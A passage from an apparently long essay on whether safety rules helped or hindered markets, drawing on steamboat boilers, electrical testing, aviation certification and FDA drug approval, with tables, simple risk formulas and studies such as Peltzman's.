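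Langlois and colleagues matched explosions on the western rivers with estimates of how far passengers and crew travelled. The table shows averages of their yearly rates, excluding 1838.

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1830 | 54 | 390 |
| 1831–1837 | 19 | 170 |
| 1839–1852 | 9 | 88 |
| 1853–1860 | 2 | 28 |

The rate of steamboat explosions was half as high after the 1838 law as before it, but the rate had been falling since the 1820s, and Langlois and colleagues' statistical analysis found that the law did not halve it. They did find that the 1852 law had a dramatic initial effect. Their figures imply 16 explosions in 1852 and five in 1853, when traffic was heavier. A campaigner for the law boasted in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* that not one passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries in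 the law's first seven months.

Langlois and colleagues still credit other causes with much of the longer decline. Besides the doctor pump, wrought iron was replacing brittle cast iron at the ends of boilers. The federal government had also paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study explosions in the 1830s. Its researchers blew up boilers in a quarry and disproved the popular theory that water in a boiler broke down into explosive hydrogen. Few rivermen saw the report until 1849, when the government printed 10,000 copies of long extracts from it.

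The 1852 law also seems to have stimulated invention. Inventors obtained about 30 patents for steam gauges between 1850 and 1860, and almost none before then. Not every new device succeeded. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008) describes the controversy over the Evans safety guard, which the Treasury introduced under the law.

But the figures don't show that safer boats attracted more passengers. Passenger travel on the western rivers grew 46-fold between 1825 and 1852, while boilers were exploding regularly. It grew by about 10 per cent a year in the eight years before the law and about 4 per cent a year in the eight years after. Railways were taking passengers by then, and a financial panic struck in 1857, so the slowdown doesn't show that the law did harm. But the figures do make it hard to argue that fear of explosions was holding steamboats back before the law.

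Enforcement remained uneven. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, overloaded with released Union prisoners and running on a badly repaired boiler, exploded near Memphis and killed well over a thousand people. In 1871 Congress placed local inspectors under a national service with uniform rules, and extended licensing to masters and mates. The data series that Langlois and colleagues use ends in 1860, so it can't be used to estimate how many lives the 1871 changes saved.

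### Insurance with an inspector attached

None of these laws applied to factories. In 1869, Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* said that there were hundreds of boilers on land for every one on water, and that those on land had almost no state supervision. The magazine called for compulsory inspection.

A private alternative, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, had opened in Connecticut in 1866, a year after the *Sultana* disaster, according to Design World. The company regularly inspected the boilers of the factory owners it insured. If an inspector found a dangerous boiler, the company could demand repairs or a lower working pressure, or refuse cover. Unlike the steamboat inspectors of 1838, who collected their fee whether or not a boiler later burst, the company lost money when an insured boiler burst, so it had a reason to hire competent inspectors and listen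 to them.

Insurance was limited as a safety requirement because owners with the worst boilers could go without it. This also makes its effect hard to measure, since insured boilers might have been safer even if nobody had inspected them.

Inspectors also couldn't see every defect. In March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The cause was a crack hidden inside a riveted seam where two plates overlapped. Preventing that kind of failure required a rule about how to build boilers. Massachusetts adopted one in 1907 and Ohio in 1911, so manufacturers faced the prospect of a different rule in every state.

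The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) appointed a committee in 1911 to write a common standard. It published the 1914 edition of its Boiler Code in early 1915. The code had no legal force until a state or city adopted it, and boiler makers lobbied states to do so, because one design could then be sold in all of them. Its central formula was:

*P* = *TtE* / *RF*

Here *P* is the highest working pressure allowed, *T* the strength of the metal, *t* its thickness and *R* the inside radius of the shell. *E* is the strength of the seam as a fraction of the strength of the solid plate. *F* is the safety factor, which the code normally set at five, so in theory a boiler would burst only at five times its working pressure.

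Suppose the iron in the standard steamboat boiler of 1852 could bear 45,000 pounds per square inch and its seams were 56 per cent as strong as the plate. The formula then gives a limit of about 60 pounds per square inch, little more than half of what Congress had allowed. For a boiler of the same diameter made of half-inch steel that could bear 55,000 pounds per square inch, with seams 94 per cent as strong as the plate, the limit is nearly 250. The code therefore let manufacturers build for whatever pressure a customer wanted, provided they made the boiler strong enough.

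Histories of the boiler code often repeat a count of at least 10,000 boiler explosions in North America between 1870 and 1910, with 1,300 to 1,400 a year by the end of that period. Explosions later became rare, even as boiler pressures rose. Large American power stations ran at around 200 pounds per square inch in the early 1900s. A station near Boston reached 1,200 in 1925, and one in Ohio reached 4,500 in 1957.

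We would expect this pattern if safety had lifted a physical limit, but it doesn't show how much the code contributed. Better steel, welding and narrow water tubes also made high pressures possible. The code sometimes lagged behind such improvements, and did not permit welded drums for power boilers until 1931. The early explosion counts also mix deadly explosions with split tubes and cracked heating boilers. The capacity of steam engines in American factories grew roughly twelvefold between 1870 and 1909, before the code, so the annual number of explosions could rise even if each boiler was becoming safer.

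### Fire insurers and electricity

Electric light replaced the open flame of the gas lamp, but The Roots of Progress notes that early electrical installations made fires more likely because many of the products and much of the wiring were shoddy. Householders couldn't judge the insulation on wires inside their walls. Fire insurers had to pay when it failed, and they had the money to find out which products were safe.

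New York's fire insurers published wiring rules in 1881, and owners who followed such rules could get cheaper insurance. In 1893 insurers sent William Merrill, an electrical engineer, to examine the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair. The following year he opened a small testing laboratory in Chicago with their backing, which became Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1901.

The United States had several competing sets of wiring rules by the mid-1890s. Representatives of insurers, engineers, architects and the electrical industry combined them into the National Electrical Code of 1897. UL tested products for safety, and the code set rules for installing them. Cities later wrote the code into law.

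A manufacturer paid UL to test a sample, and a product that passed went on a list that insurers and building inspectors trusted. From 1906 UL also inspected factories and supplied labels for the goods, so that a maker couldn't submit a good sample and then sell a worse product. Small firms paid as much for testing as large ones, but an unknown firm could now show that its switch was as safe as a famous competitor's. Buyers only had to look for a label. A UL listing was formally voluntary, unlike the approval that a drug needs before sale, but a product without one could be hard to insure or install.

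New York had no effective rules in October 1889, when a lineman died in a tangle of overhead wires in front of a lunchtime crowd. After a court fight with the electric companies, the city began cutting down unsafe wires that December, and many streets went back to gas or stayed dark for weeks. Thomas Edison, whose company sold direct current, used such deaths to argue for banning his rivals' alternating current. A ban would have hurt the spread of electricity far more than the insurers' rules did, because alternating current was much cheaper to send over long distances.

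The New York episode makes it plausible that good wiring rules avoided a backlash elsewhere. But the only evidence that they increased adoption is that adoption rose after they were introduced. About 8 per cent of American homes had electricity in 1907 and 68 per cent in 1930. Over the same years, electricity also became much cheaper, lamps became more efficient, and the grid reached far more streets. Isolating the label's effect would require comparing places that relied on it with similar places that didn't.

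### Does liability encourage invention?

Economists have made similar comparisons for legal liability, though they measured invention rather than adoption. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, studied American manufacturers in the early 1980s, comparing liability insurance costs in different industries with firms' research spending as a share of sales and the number of new products they introduced.

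From low to moderate liability costs, firms that faced higher costs did more research and introduced more products. At very high costs, the relationship reversed. At the average liability cost in the sample, liability raised research spending by about 15 per cent. The effect was clearer for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which is consistent with firms redesigning products to avoid lawsuits.

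But the study compares industries that differ in many ways. Inventive firms may sell less familiar products, which insurers charge more to cover. Some of the relationship could therefore exist because invention raises liability costs.

Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo reduced this problem by studying sudden events. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021) examines a scandal in late 2009, when newspapers reported that hospitals had given patients far too much radiation in CT scans. At one Los Angeles hospital, more than 200 people had received about eight times the intended dose. Galasso and Luo compared patents for radiation-based diagnostic devices with patents for other medical technologies, before and after the news. Patents for radiation devices rose relative to the others, especially for inventions that reduced the risk, and more new products reached the market.

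The comparison makes it likely that the scandal caused the increase. It doesn't show how much of the increase came from fear of lawsuits, because hospitals were also demanding safer scanners and regulators were paying more attention. It also doesn't show that patients had more scans.

In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Galasso and Luo found a case in which liability risk reduced innovation. A small company, Vitek, had made jaw implants containing Teflon from the chemical company DuPont. Many of the implants failed, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had much more money. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants alarmed other suppliers too, and several stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Patenting of medical implants fell by about a third relative to other medical devices, while the suppliers' patenting of such materials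 showed no significant change.

DuPont earned very little from the Teflon in each implant and had not designed the implants, so leaving the market was cheaper than trying to make them safer. An elevator maker who feared a lawsuit could build a better catch, but a supplier of raw material could do little except stop selling it. In 1998 Congress protected most suppliers of implant materials from such suits, while leaving implant makers liable. Patents are an imperfect measure of what patients lost before then, since some of the lost patents could have been for bad implants as well as good ones.

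## Why did the aviation industry ask to be regulated?

In 1920 American insurers tried to do for aircraft what they had done for electrical goods. Five companies formed an association to insure flying, and it graded more than 200 pilots on their experience and accident records. It also had Underwriters Laboratories (UL) register pilots and aircraft and certify aircraft as airworthy. By mid-1923 UL had certified 39 pilots and only ten aircraft, according to Watner's *Chaos in the Air?*, a libertarian history of early flying. The association broke up in 1926 after heavy losses.

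The UL label worked for light switches largely because builders needed insurance and an inspector's approval, but a pilot could take off without either. Insurers also had few aircraft to spread their losses across, and the courts had not settled who was liable for a crash.

### Flying before 1926

After the First World War, an American could buy a surplus army trainer for about $300, roughly the price of a Model T Ford, and start selling rides. The pilot needed no licence, the aircraft needed no certificate, and no federal rules applied in the air, according to Nick Komons's history of early federal aviation policy, which Watner quotes. A few states and cities had their own rules. The Aero Club of America, a private body, had certified 3,544 pilots by 1919, but it could punish a reckless pilot only by barring him from competitions and record attempts.

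Many of these pilots were barnstormers, who flew from town to town performing stunts and carrying passengers. Time's *Aeronautics Dangerous Gypsies* reports an industry count for 1922, when about 1,200 civilian aircraft were flying. Established companies operated half of them and had 12 accidents, which injured seven people. The barnstormers had 122 accidents, which injured 100.

The count came from the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, which represented aircraft manufacturers and had a reason to blame outsiders. The count also isn't adjusted for how much each group flew, and barnstormers selling short rides took off and landed very often. The best-known troupe, the Gates Flying Circus, claimed to have carried at least 750,000 passengers without seriously injuring any of them.

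Established companies struggled to raise money. *Airlines and Air Mail* (Van der Linden, 2002) argues that investors would not accept aviation's large risks without safety rules and some promise of income. *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* (Downs) adds that the new airlines had no liability insurance, no suitable aircraft, and almost no airports.

### Who wanted a law, and why

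From 1921, a small group of aviation executives and enthusiasts lobbied Congress for federal rules. Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, told a congressman that "this is the only industry that favors having itself regulated by the government". Downs considers Hoover's claim not quite accurate. Some railways had wanted a federal safety law in the 1890s to replace conflicting state laws.

In 1925 a committee that Hoover's department had set up with the American Engineering Council named four obstacles to civil aviation: flying had no clear legal status, the government had no policy to encourage it, no available aircraft could carry traffic at a profit, and, as a result, neither the public nor business had confidence in it. The committee recommended licences and inspections, and wanted the law to treat airlines as common carriers, which would limit their liability.

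William MacCracken, the Chicago lawyer who wrote much of the eventual law, wanted above all to convince people that aircraft were safe. He said the government would have to "ride herd on a lot of this barnstorming". This plan could both build buyers' trust and avoid a backlash. Established companies also had a commercial reason to support it, since strict inspection would remove competitors who flew worn-out army aircraft.

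Van der Linden stresses that aviation companies wanted operating rules for safety but did not want the government to control their business. In late 1925 the trade magazine Aviation warned manufacturers and operators about strict regulation. The companies also wanted the government to provide beacons, maps and weather reports, which they did not count as a subsidy. According to EBSCO, the airlines were too small and financially unstable to maintain a network of airways themselves. Their support for a law that combined inspection with free infrastructure doesn't show that they would have welcomed inspection alone.

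Several attempts to pass a law failed between 1921 and 1924. Southern defenders of states' rights defeated the first bill, a weaker successor didn't satisfy the aviation community, and later efforts suffered from poor leadership in Congress and a lack of interest from both legislators and the public. Downs thinks the Kelly Act of February 1925, which let private companies carry airmail, made regulation inevitable because it drew big business into aviation. That September a naval airship crashed, and General Billy Mitchell publicly accused the military leadership of criminal negligence. President Calvin Coolidge responded by appointing a board under the banker Dwight Morrow, which heard 99 witnesses and recommended a civil aviation bureau. Coolidge endorsed the idea in his *Special Message to Congress* (1925) and signed the law in May 1926.

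### What the Air Commerce Act did

The *Air Commerce Act of 1926* gave the U.S. Secretary of Commerce both a duty "to foster air commerce" and the power to regulate it. The Secretary had to examine pilots and mechanics, rate aircraft for airworthiness, and write traffic rules. Before registering a new aircraft, he could demand its design, the calculations behind it, and details of its materials. He could also accept reports from qualified people employed by the manufacturer, so the government didn't need an engineer in every factory. Anyone who lost a certificate could demand a public hearing within 20 days.

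The Act also required the Secretary to investigate accidents and make their causes public. In return for accepting these rules, airlines got government-funded services. Along designated airways, the Secretary could build and run beacons and emergency landing fields, but not airports, and the Weather Bureau had to supply forecasts for pilots.

The first regulations came out on 31 December 1926. The FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a short history by today's aviation regulator, says that owners, pilots and mechanics had until May 1927 to apply for licences and could be fined $500 if they did not. MacCracken, who ran the new Aeronautics Branch, consulted the industry on the rules and told manufacturers that he would rely mainly on voluntary compliance. By mid-1929 his branch had seven standard radio beacons working. Pilots who could not see the ground could use the beacons' sound signals to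 tell whether they were on course.

Barnstormers lost the most from regulation. Inspectors condemned many of their old aircraft and enforced rules against commercial stunt flying, and the Gates Flying Circus disbanded in 1929. If the circus's passenger count is even roughly right, the Act helped end a business that had flown more Americans than the airlines had.

### Did the rules bring passengers?

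Airline travel grew enormously after the Act and became much less deadly. These are rounded figures for American scheduled airlines.

| Year | Passengers | Passenger deaths per 100 million passenger-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1926 | 6,000 | Too little traffic for a useful rate |
| 1930 | 400,000 | 28 |
| 1940 | 3 million | 3 |
| 1950 | 19 million | 1 |
| 1960 | 58 million | 1 |
| 1970 | 170 million | 0.1 (average for 1966–1970) |

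Much of the early investment came before the law. *Transportation and communication in the United States 1925* lists nine airmail contracts by the end of that year. National Air Transport, which won the route from Chicago to Dallas, formed in May 1925 with authorised capital of $10 million. Investors may have expected federal rules to follow, but they didn't wait for them. The Post Office already required its contractors to obtain certificates of airworthiness for pilots and aircraft, so the most important companies did face a safety requirement.

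Airmail payments are the main rival explanation for the growth. The Kelly Act gave contractors up to 80 per cent of the postage on the mail they carried. In 1926 Congress switched to paying them by weight, at up to $3 a pound for the first 1,000 miles, which could exceed the postage. The Post Office simplified its rates in February 1927, which caused an airmail deficit. Even so, van der Linden finds that most contractors lost money at first.

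Passenger fares alone could not support an early airline, as an experiment in California showed. In 1928 Western Air Express began flying passengers between Los Angeles and San Francisco, using a $155,000 loan from a fund that the Guggenheim family had set up to promote aviation. Its three Fokker airliners had comfortable cabins and ran with 99 per cent reliability. Tickets cost as much as $50, but the line lost money because the fares from ten seats could not cover the cost of a flight.

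Britain required pilot licences and certificates of airworthiness from 1919 but at first paid its airlines no subsidy. By the end of February 1921, every British airline had stopped flying to the Continent, where they had competed with subsidised French airlines. Services resumed within weeks, once the British government agreed to subsidise them too. Safety rules alone were not enough to sustain an airline in the early 1920s, though they may still have helped.

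Two other changes came at about the same time as the American rules. In May 1927 Charles Lindbergh, an airmail pilot, flew alone from New York to Paris, and investors rushed to buy aviation shares. New air-cooled engines were lighter and more reliable than the water-cooled ones they replaced. The US Navy had pushed manufacturers to develop them because it needed powerful, easily maintained engines for the planes on its aircraft carriers. The Ford Tri-Motor, which used three such engines, could carry ten passengers.

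Passenger numbers rose only to about 9,000 in 1927, then grew roughly fivefold in 1928. That timing fits the licences, Lindbergh's flight, the new engines and the stock market boom equally well. The Act applied to the whole country, so there are no states without it to compare against. Its beacons and weather reports probably made regular night flying safer, but the Post Office had already lit most of the transcontinental route by 1925.

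One provision, on disclosing the causes of accidents, can be linked more closely to a change in what airlines bought. For several years the Commerce Department published accident statistics but kept its findings on individual crashes secret. In March 1931 a Fokker of the model Western had bought lost a wing over Kansas, killing the football coach Knute Rockne and seven others. Public pressure forced the department to discuss the cause, and the department temporarily grounded many of these aircraft. Airlines turned away from wooden wings, which could rot or come unglued out of sight, and manufacturers had a stronger reason to build all-metal airliners.

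### The Comet

Britain's de Havilland built the first jet airliner, the Comet, which began carrying passengers in May 1952. It was far faster than its propeller-driven rivals and flew above most bad weather. Pumps raised the cabin's air pressure on each flight to keep passengers comfortable at that height, and the pressure fell again on the way down.

In January 1954 a Comet broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline withdrew its Comets, modified them and resumed flights in March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples and killed 21. Britain then withdrew the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness.

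Investigators put a Comet fuselage in a tank, filled it with water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure. Like boiler inspectors, they used water to avoid an explosion if the shell failed. The cabin burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. Repeated stretching had started a crack at the corner of an opening, where stress was highest, that spread until the skin tore.

By mid-1953, when the Comet had been carrying passengers for more than a year, de Havilland had put a section of cabin through about 16,000 pressure cycles. But its engineers had earlier raised the same section to twice its working pressure to prove its strength. This had probably made the metal around the openings more resistant to cracking than the metal in an ordinary Comet, so the test did not reliably measure how long the cabins in service would last.

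A redesigned Comet crossed the Atlantic with passengers in October 1958, three weeks before the Boeing 707 did. The Comet carried around 80 people, while the 707 was faster and could carry well over 100. De Havilland built 114 Comets of all versions, and Boeing sold more than 850 civilian 707s. De Havilland lost four years and several orders because of the accidents, but the 707 might have outsold the Comet anyway because it was larger. Boeing had been developing its prototype since 1952, partly because it hoped to sell tankers to the US Air Force.

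Airlines kept buying jets after the Comet crashes, but they bought them from other manufacturers. In the food market, by contrast, one poisoning can drive customers away from every seller. De Havilland, which made the Comet, bore most of the commercial damage, while its rivals could use the British investigators' findings to design stronger cabins with little loss of their own.

### How far may a twin-engine airliner fly from an airport?

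In 1953 American regulators barred airliners with two or three engines from flying more than 60 minutes from a suitable airport, measured at their speed with one engine stopped. Piston engines failed fairly often, and an aircraft that had lost one needed to land before it lost another. Regulators exempted three-engine jets in 1964, but the limit still applied to two-engine airliners.

A large twin-engine jet flies roughly 400 nautical miles in 60 minutes. Gander in Newfoundland and Shannon in Ireland are about 1,700 nautical miles apart, so more than half the direct route between them is beyond that distance from either one. Twins had to detour through Greenland and Iceland, which wasted fuel and time, so airlines mostly crossed the ocean in aircraft with three or four engines. Outside the United States, some airlines followed a looser international guideline of 90 minutes and flew Airbus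 twins over water in the 1970s.

Jet engines were much more reliable than piston engines, and Boeing wanted to sell its twin-engine 767 for Atlantic routes. In 1985 the FAA agreed to let twin-engine planes fly up to 120 minutes from an airport, instead of 60, if their engines met a target for failures in flight. It added a 180-minute limit with a stricter target in 1988.

| Distance from an airport | Target for engine shutdowns in flight | Equivalent |
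|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 per 1,000 engine hours | One in 20,000 hours |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 per 1,000 engine hours | One in 50,000 hours |

The targets reflect a simple calculation. If each engine fails *r* times an hour, the chance that one of the two fails during a flight of *T* hours is about 2*rT*. The chance that the other then fails during a diversion of *D* hours is about *rD*. Multiplying these gives the chance of losing both:

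*P* ≈ 2*r*²*TD*

On an eight-hour flight with a two-hour diversion, the chance of both engines failing is about one in 12 million if they just meet the 120-minute target. With a three-hour diversion and the 180-minute target, the chance is about one in 52 million. The permitted diversion time grew by half, but the calculated risk fell by about three-quarters because the formula squares the failure rate.

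The formula assumes that engines fail independently, but they don't always. In 1983 mechanics left oil seals out of all three engines of an American airliner, and all three stopped over the sea near Miami before the crew restarted one. The FAA therefore also regulated maintenance, and airlines try not to let one mechanic do the same job on both engines. Fire suppression in the cargo hold must last for the whole diversion with time to spare. An airline normally had to operate the aircraft for a year before flying it up to 120 minutes from an airport, and for another year at that limit before flying it up to 180.

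With a 120-minute limit, the circles around Gander and Shannon nearly meet, and an airport in Iceland covers the gap. During the 1990s the 767 became the most common airliner on the North Atlantic. California and Hawaii are over 2,000 nautical miles apart with no airport between them, so that route needed the 180-minute limit. Boeing won 180-minute approval for its larger 777 in 1995, before the aircraft had carried a paying passenger, because it had completed an unusually long test programme.

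This is better evidence than the growth after 1926, because the rule directly controlled who could fly where. Better engines removed a physical limit, and a measurable target let airlines use them. But the 60-minute limit had outlasted the piston engines that justified it, and it probably kept twin-engine aircraft off some ocean routes for several years. Engine makers would have had good reasons to improve reliability even without the rule, since a failed engine is expensive on any route.

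### Sharing data about near misses

By the 1990s American airliners crashed so rarely that accidents gave investigators little new information. In 1997 airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to find dangers before they caused accidents. Higgins's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* describes the team's two main sources of data. Recorders collect thousands of measurements on every flight, and staff can report mistakes anonymously and without punishment. The paper proposes a similar body for AI companies.

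If crews keep approaching one runway too fast, each airline may see only two or three cases and treat them as individual errors. Analysts with pooled records can find dozens of cases at that runway and look for a common cause, such as a confusing procedure. The team compares possible remedies by how many past accidents each might have prevented and how practical it would be. Members then adopt the best ones, mostly without waiting for a new rule.

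Higgins notes that the members agreed not to compete on safety, and that airlines don't advertise themselves as safer than their rivals. Otis did the opposite when he listed the deaths on other makers' elevators. Airlines have more to lose from such advertising, because it would remind passengers that planes crash and make companies slower to share embarrassing data.

The team aimed to cut the risk of death on American commercial flights by 80 per cent within ten years, and officials reported a fall of 83 per cent by 2008. They credited new aircraft and regulations as well as the team's work. For example, the FAA had ordered airlines to install better terrain warning systems, which help prevent one of the deadliest kinds of crash. The fall therefore reflects the work of the whole system, and there was no airline outside that system to compare it with. Flying was already very safe in 1997,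 so the improvement probably persuaded few more people to fly.

Collecting data also doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near the airport more than 15,000 times since late 2021.

### What certification costs

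Airlines can spread the cost of certifying a new design over hundreds of expensive aircraft and millions of tickets, but a company that makes small private aircraft may sell only a few dozen a year. American manufacturers shipped nearly 18,000 small aircraft and business jets in 1978 but fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and many pilots were still flying designs from the 1950s.

Certification was only one cause of this collapse. Manufacturers blamed lawsuits over old aircraft, and a recession and higher fuel prices also reduced demand. In 1994 Congress barred most suits against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old. Shipments roughly tripled by 2000, although the certification rules had barely changed. This suggests that liability had been a large part of the problem, but the economy was also booming, and sales stayed far below their 1978 level.

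The evidence against certification is clearer for individual devices. An angle-of-attack indicator warns a pilot that the wing is close to losing lift, a common cause of fatal accidents in small aircraft. Amateur builders could fit a cheap one, but owners of certified aircraft needed costly approval, which slowed adoption until the FAA simplified the process in 2014. Congress had ordered a wider reform in 2013, after finding that regulatory barriers were discouraging new designs, and in 2017 the FAA replaced many detailed design rules for small aircraft with general performance goals.

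Aircraft that amateurs build from kits or plans don't need a standard certificate, so they show what designers do with more freedom. Builders adopted composite materials and electronic displays early. But in 2011 amateur-built aircraft made up about a tenth of American private aircraft and had about a fifth of the fatal accidents. Some of that gap comes from inexperienced builders testing their own work, so the gap overstates what certification alone prevents.

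Certification can also encourage a large manufacturer to keep revising an old design. Boeing developed the 737 MAX from an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, partly to spare airlines expensive pilot retraining. Its new engines changed how the aircraft handled, and Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on readings from a single faulty sensor. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months in the United States, at a cost to Boeing of roughly $20 billion.

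## Did proof of safety create the market for medicines or shrink it?

An airline that bought the Boeing 767 could look up how often its engines had failed, but a patient who takes a pill and gets better can't tell whether the pill helped, because people recover from many illnesses without treatment. Since 1962 American companies have had to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is both safe and effective before they can sell it. Some scholars argue that this requirement gives doctors and patients a reason to buy new medicines, while others argue that it stops companies from developing many good ones.

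### From honest labels to proof

*Pharmaceutical Lemons* (Katz, 2007) describes a nineteenth-century market in which most medicines did not work and many made patients worse. The physician Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that mankind would be better off if all of them were sunk in the sea. In 1905 the journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams estimated that Americans would spend about $75 million that year on patent medicines, much of it on alcohol, opiates and fraud.

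Adams's articles helped bring about the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906. The Act banned false labels and made companies disclose certain dangerous ingredients in medicines, such as alcohol or morphine. It did not require companies to test medicines before selling them.

In 1937 a Tennessee company made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an effective new treatment for infections, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a poisonous industrial solvent. The company did not test whether the mixture was safe before selling it. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Officials could seize the product only because its label called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 therefore required companies to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. A company could start selling if the FDA did not object within 60 days, a period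 the agency could extend to 180.

The third law grew out of an inquiry into drug prices. At Senate hearings that Estes Kefauver opened in 1959, witnesses alleged that companies patented minor variations on existing drugs and used exaggerated claims to sell them to doctors. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) doubts that Congress would have acted on these allegations without thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. The FDA had not approved thalidomide, but its American distributor had given it to doctors for experimental use, which the law hardly regulated.

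The 1962 amendments made three changes. Companies had to prove that a new drug was effective for the uses they claimed. The FDA no longer faced a deadline after which a drug could go on sale automatically. Companies also had to submit their plans for testing a drug on people, and the FDA could change or stop the tests.

The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, disputes the usual lesson of thalidomide. The FDA was still reviewing the drug when the harm became known, and two drug researchers it quotes think the 1962 rules would not have kept thalidomide off the American market. Their argument is reasonable for the rule requiring proof of effectiveness, since thalidomide did work as a sedative, but it is weaker for the rules on human testing, because thalidomide reached American patients through loosely controlled experiments.

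### How approval could create a market

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed that the used-car buyer's problem can make a whole market collapse. The same reasoning applies to drugs.

Suppose half of all drugs are worth 100 to a buyer and cost 60 to supply, while the other half are worthless and cost almost nothing to supply. A buyer who can't tell them apart has an even chance of getting something worth 100, so they will pay at most 50. Makers of good drugs would lose 10 on each sale, so they leave. Buyers then realise that only worthless drugs remain and stop buying. Buyers and sellers therefore lose the gain of 40 they would have shared on each good drug.

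Now suppose an accurate test can certify a good drug for 20. Buyers will pay up to 100 for a certified drug that costs 80 to test and supply, so trade resumes with a gain of 20. In general, the gain is 40 minus the cost of certification. If certification costs more than 40, good drugs stay off the market even though buyers would trust them once certified.

The result also depends on what share of drugs were good before certification. If 70 per cent were good, buyers would pay up to 70 without any certificate, and makers of good drugs would stay. Certification would still save buyers from wasting money on worthless drugs, but the market would exist without it. If the law required certification and it cost 50, the requirement would destroy a working market.

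Katz, a law professor, applies Akerlof's argument to drug approval. Without approval, patients spend too little on good drugs because they don't trust them, so honest companies should welcome it. The usual argument for approval is that patients waste money on bad drugs, which would give companies a reason to resist it. Katz compares approval to a university degree, which delays a graduate's first salary but may raise their income enough to make up for the delay.

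Companies have other ways to win trust, but Katz argues that these work badly for many drugs. Someone with a headache soon learns which painkiller works, whereas someone taking a drug to prevent a heart attack never finds out whether they would have had one without it. Guarantees don't work much better. In 1891 a British company promised £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its "carbolic smoke ball", which gave off useless and poisonous fumes. A customer caught influenza, sued and won. The company later offered a larger reward with more conditions attached, and claimed that the ball prevented eighteen more ailments.

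The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues argued in 2010 that approval itself gives consumers confidence in a product. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) cites their work for the view that review builds demand and encourages firms to enter a market.

Like other costly rules, requiring approval can also raise a company's profits by keeping out competitors. *Peltzman Revisited*, an economics working paper, found that when the United States made generic drugs easier to approve after 2017, more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. High profits on approved drugs are therefore weak evidence that approval has made patients trust medicines more.

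The history before 1938 doesn't answer the question either. Katz's account explains how quack medicines could sell well while good ones were missing: quack medicines were cheap to make and needed only a few believers. But chemists had not yet discovered many good drugs. German companies led the world in synthetic drugs in the early twentieth century, although Germany did not require them to prove in advance that a new drug was safe. A company like Bayer could build a reputation that gave buyers some of the assurance a certificate would. American companies introduced many important drugs in the twenty years after the 1938 Act, but antibiotics and other scientific advances would explain much of that growth even without the Act.

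### New drugs before and after 1962

The 1962 law is a better test because good records exist from before and after it. Peltzman counted new chemical entities, which are drugs based on a chemical that nobody had sold as a medicine before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman assumed that companies want a certain number of drugs on the market, depending on how much medicine people buy, and develop new ones to close the gap. His equation was:

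*n* = *a* + *bX* + *cP* − *kN*

*n* is the number of new chemical entities in a year, *X* measures recent prescriptions, *P* measures recent spending on doctors, and *N* is the number of drugs that companies have already introduced. He estimated the constants *a*, *b*, *c* and *k* from the years 1948 to 1962, when the equation explained 80 per cent of the variation. For the years after the law, the equation predicted 41 new drugs a year, about 25 more than companies introduced, and he attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

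Fewer new drugs could be a good thing if the missing ones were useless, so Peltzman looked for signs that the law had saved people from such drugs. If companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, demand for their new drugs should have dropped as doctors learned the truth, and it should have dropped less after 1962. He used the difference to estimate how much money the law saved, and found that this was much less than the value of the good drugs that patients lost. Overall, he calculated that the law harmed consumers as much as a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on their drug purchases.

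This estimate leaves out any lives the law saved by making drugs safer, as well as deaths from the lack of new drugs. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic magazine profile, reports that Peltzman put the net cost of preventable sickness and death at $300–400 million a year.

Peltzman accepts in a footnote that companies might have introduced more drugs after 1962 if the FDA's judgement had made new drugs more valuable to buyers. The sales figures in Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas's *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978) help test this possibility.

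| Period | New chemical entities | Average yearly sales of each | Share of all prescription drug sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–1961 | 233 | $1.7 million | 20.0% |
| 1962–1966 | 93 | $2.7 million | 8.6% |
| 1967–1971 | 76 | $3.2 million | 5.5% |

Sales of the average new drug nearly doubled, but so did sales of all prescription drugs. The average new drug had about 0.09 per cent of the market before the law and 0.07 per cent by the end of the period. So there is no sign that proof of effectiveness made doctors keener on new drugs than on old ones. The law could have increased trust in all medicines, but inflation, rising incomes and the start of Medicaid in 1965 would also have raised total sales.

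Whether approval shrank the market depends on how we measure it, since the number of new drugs fell sharply while Americans spent more and more on drugs. Peltzman's study examines only what Congress added in 1962. Companies had already been required to prove safety for 24 years, so the study can't show what would happen if they didn't have to prove anything.

### Was the law to blame?

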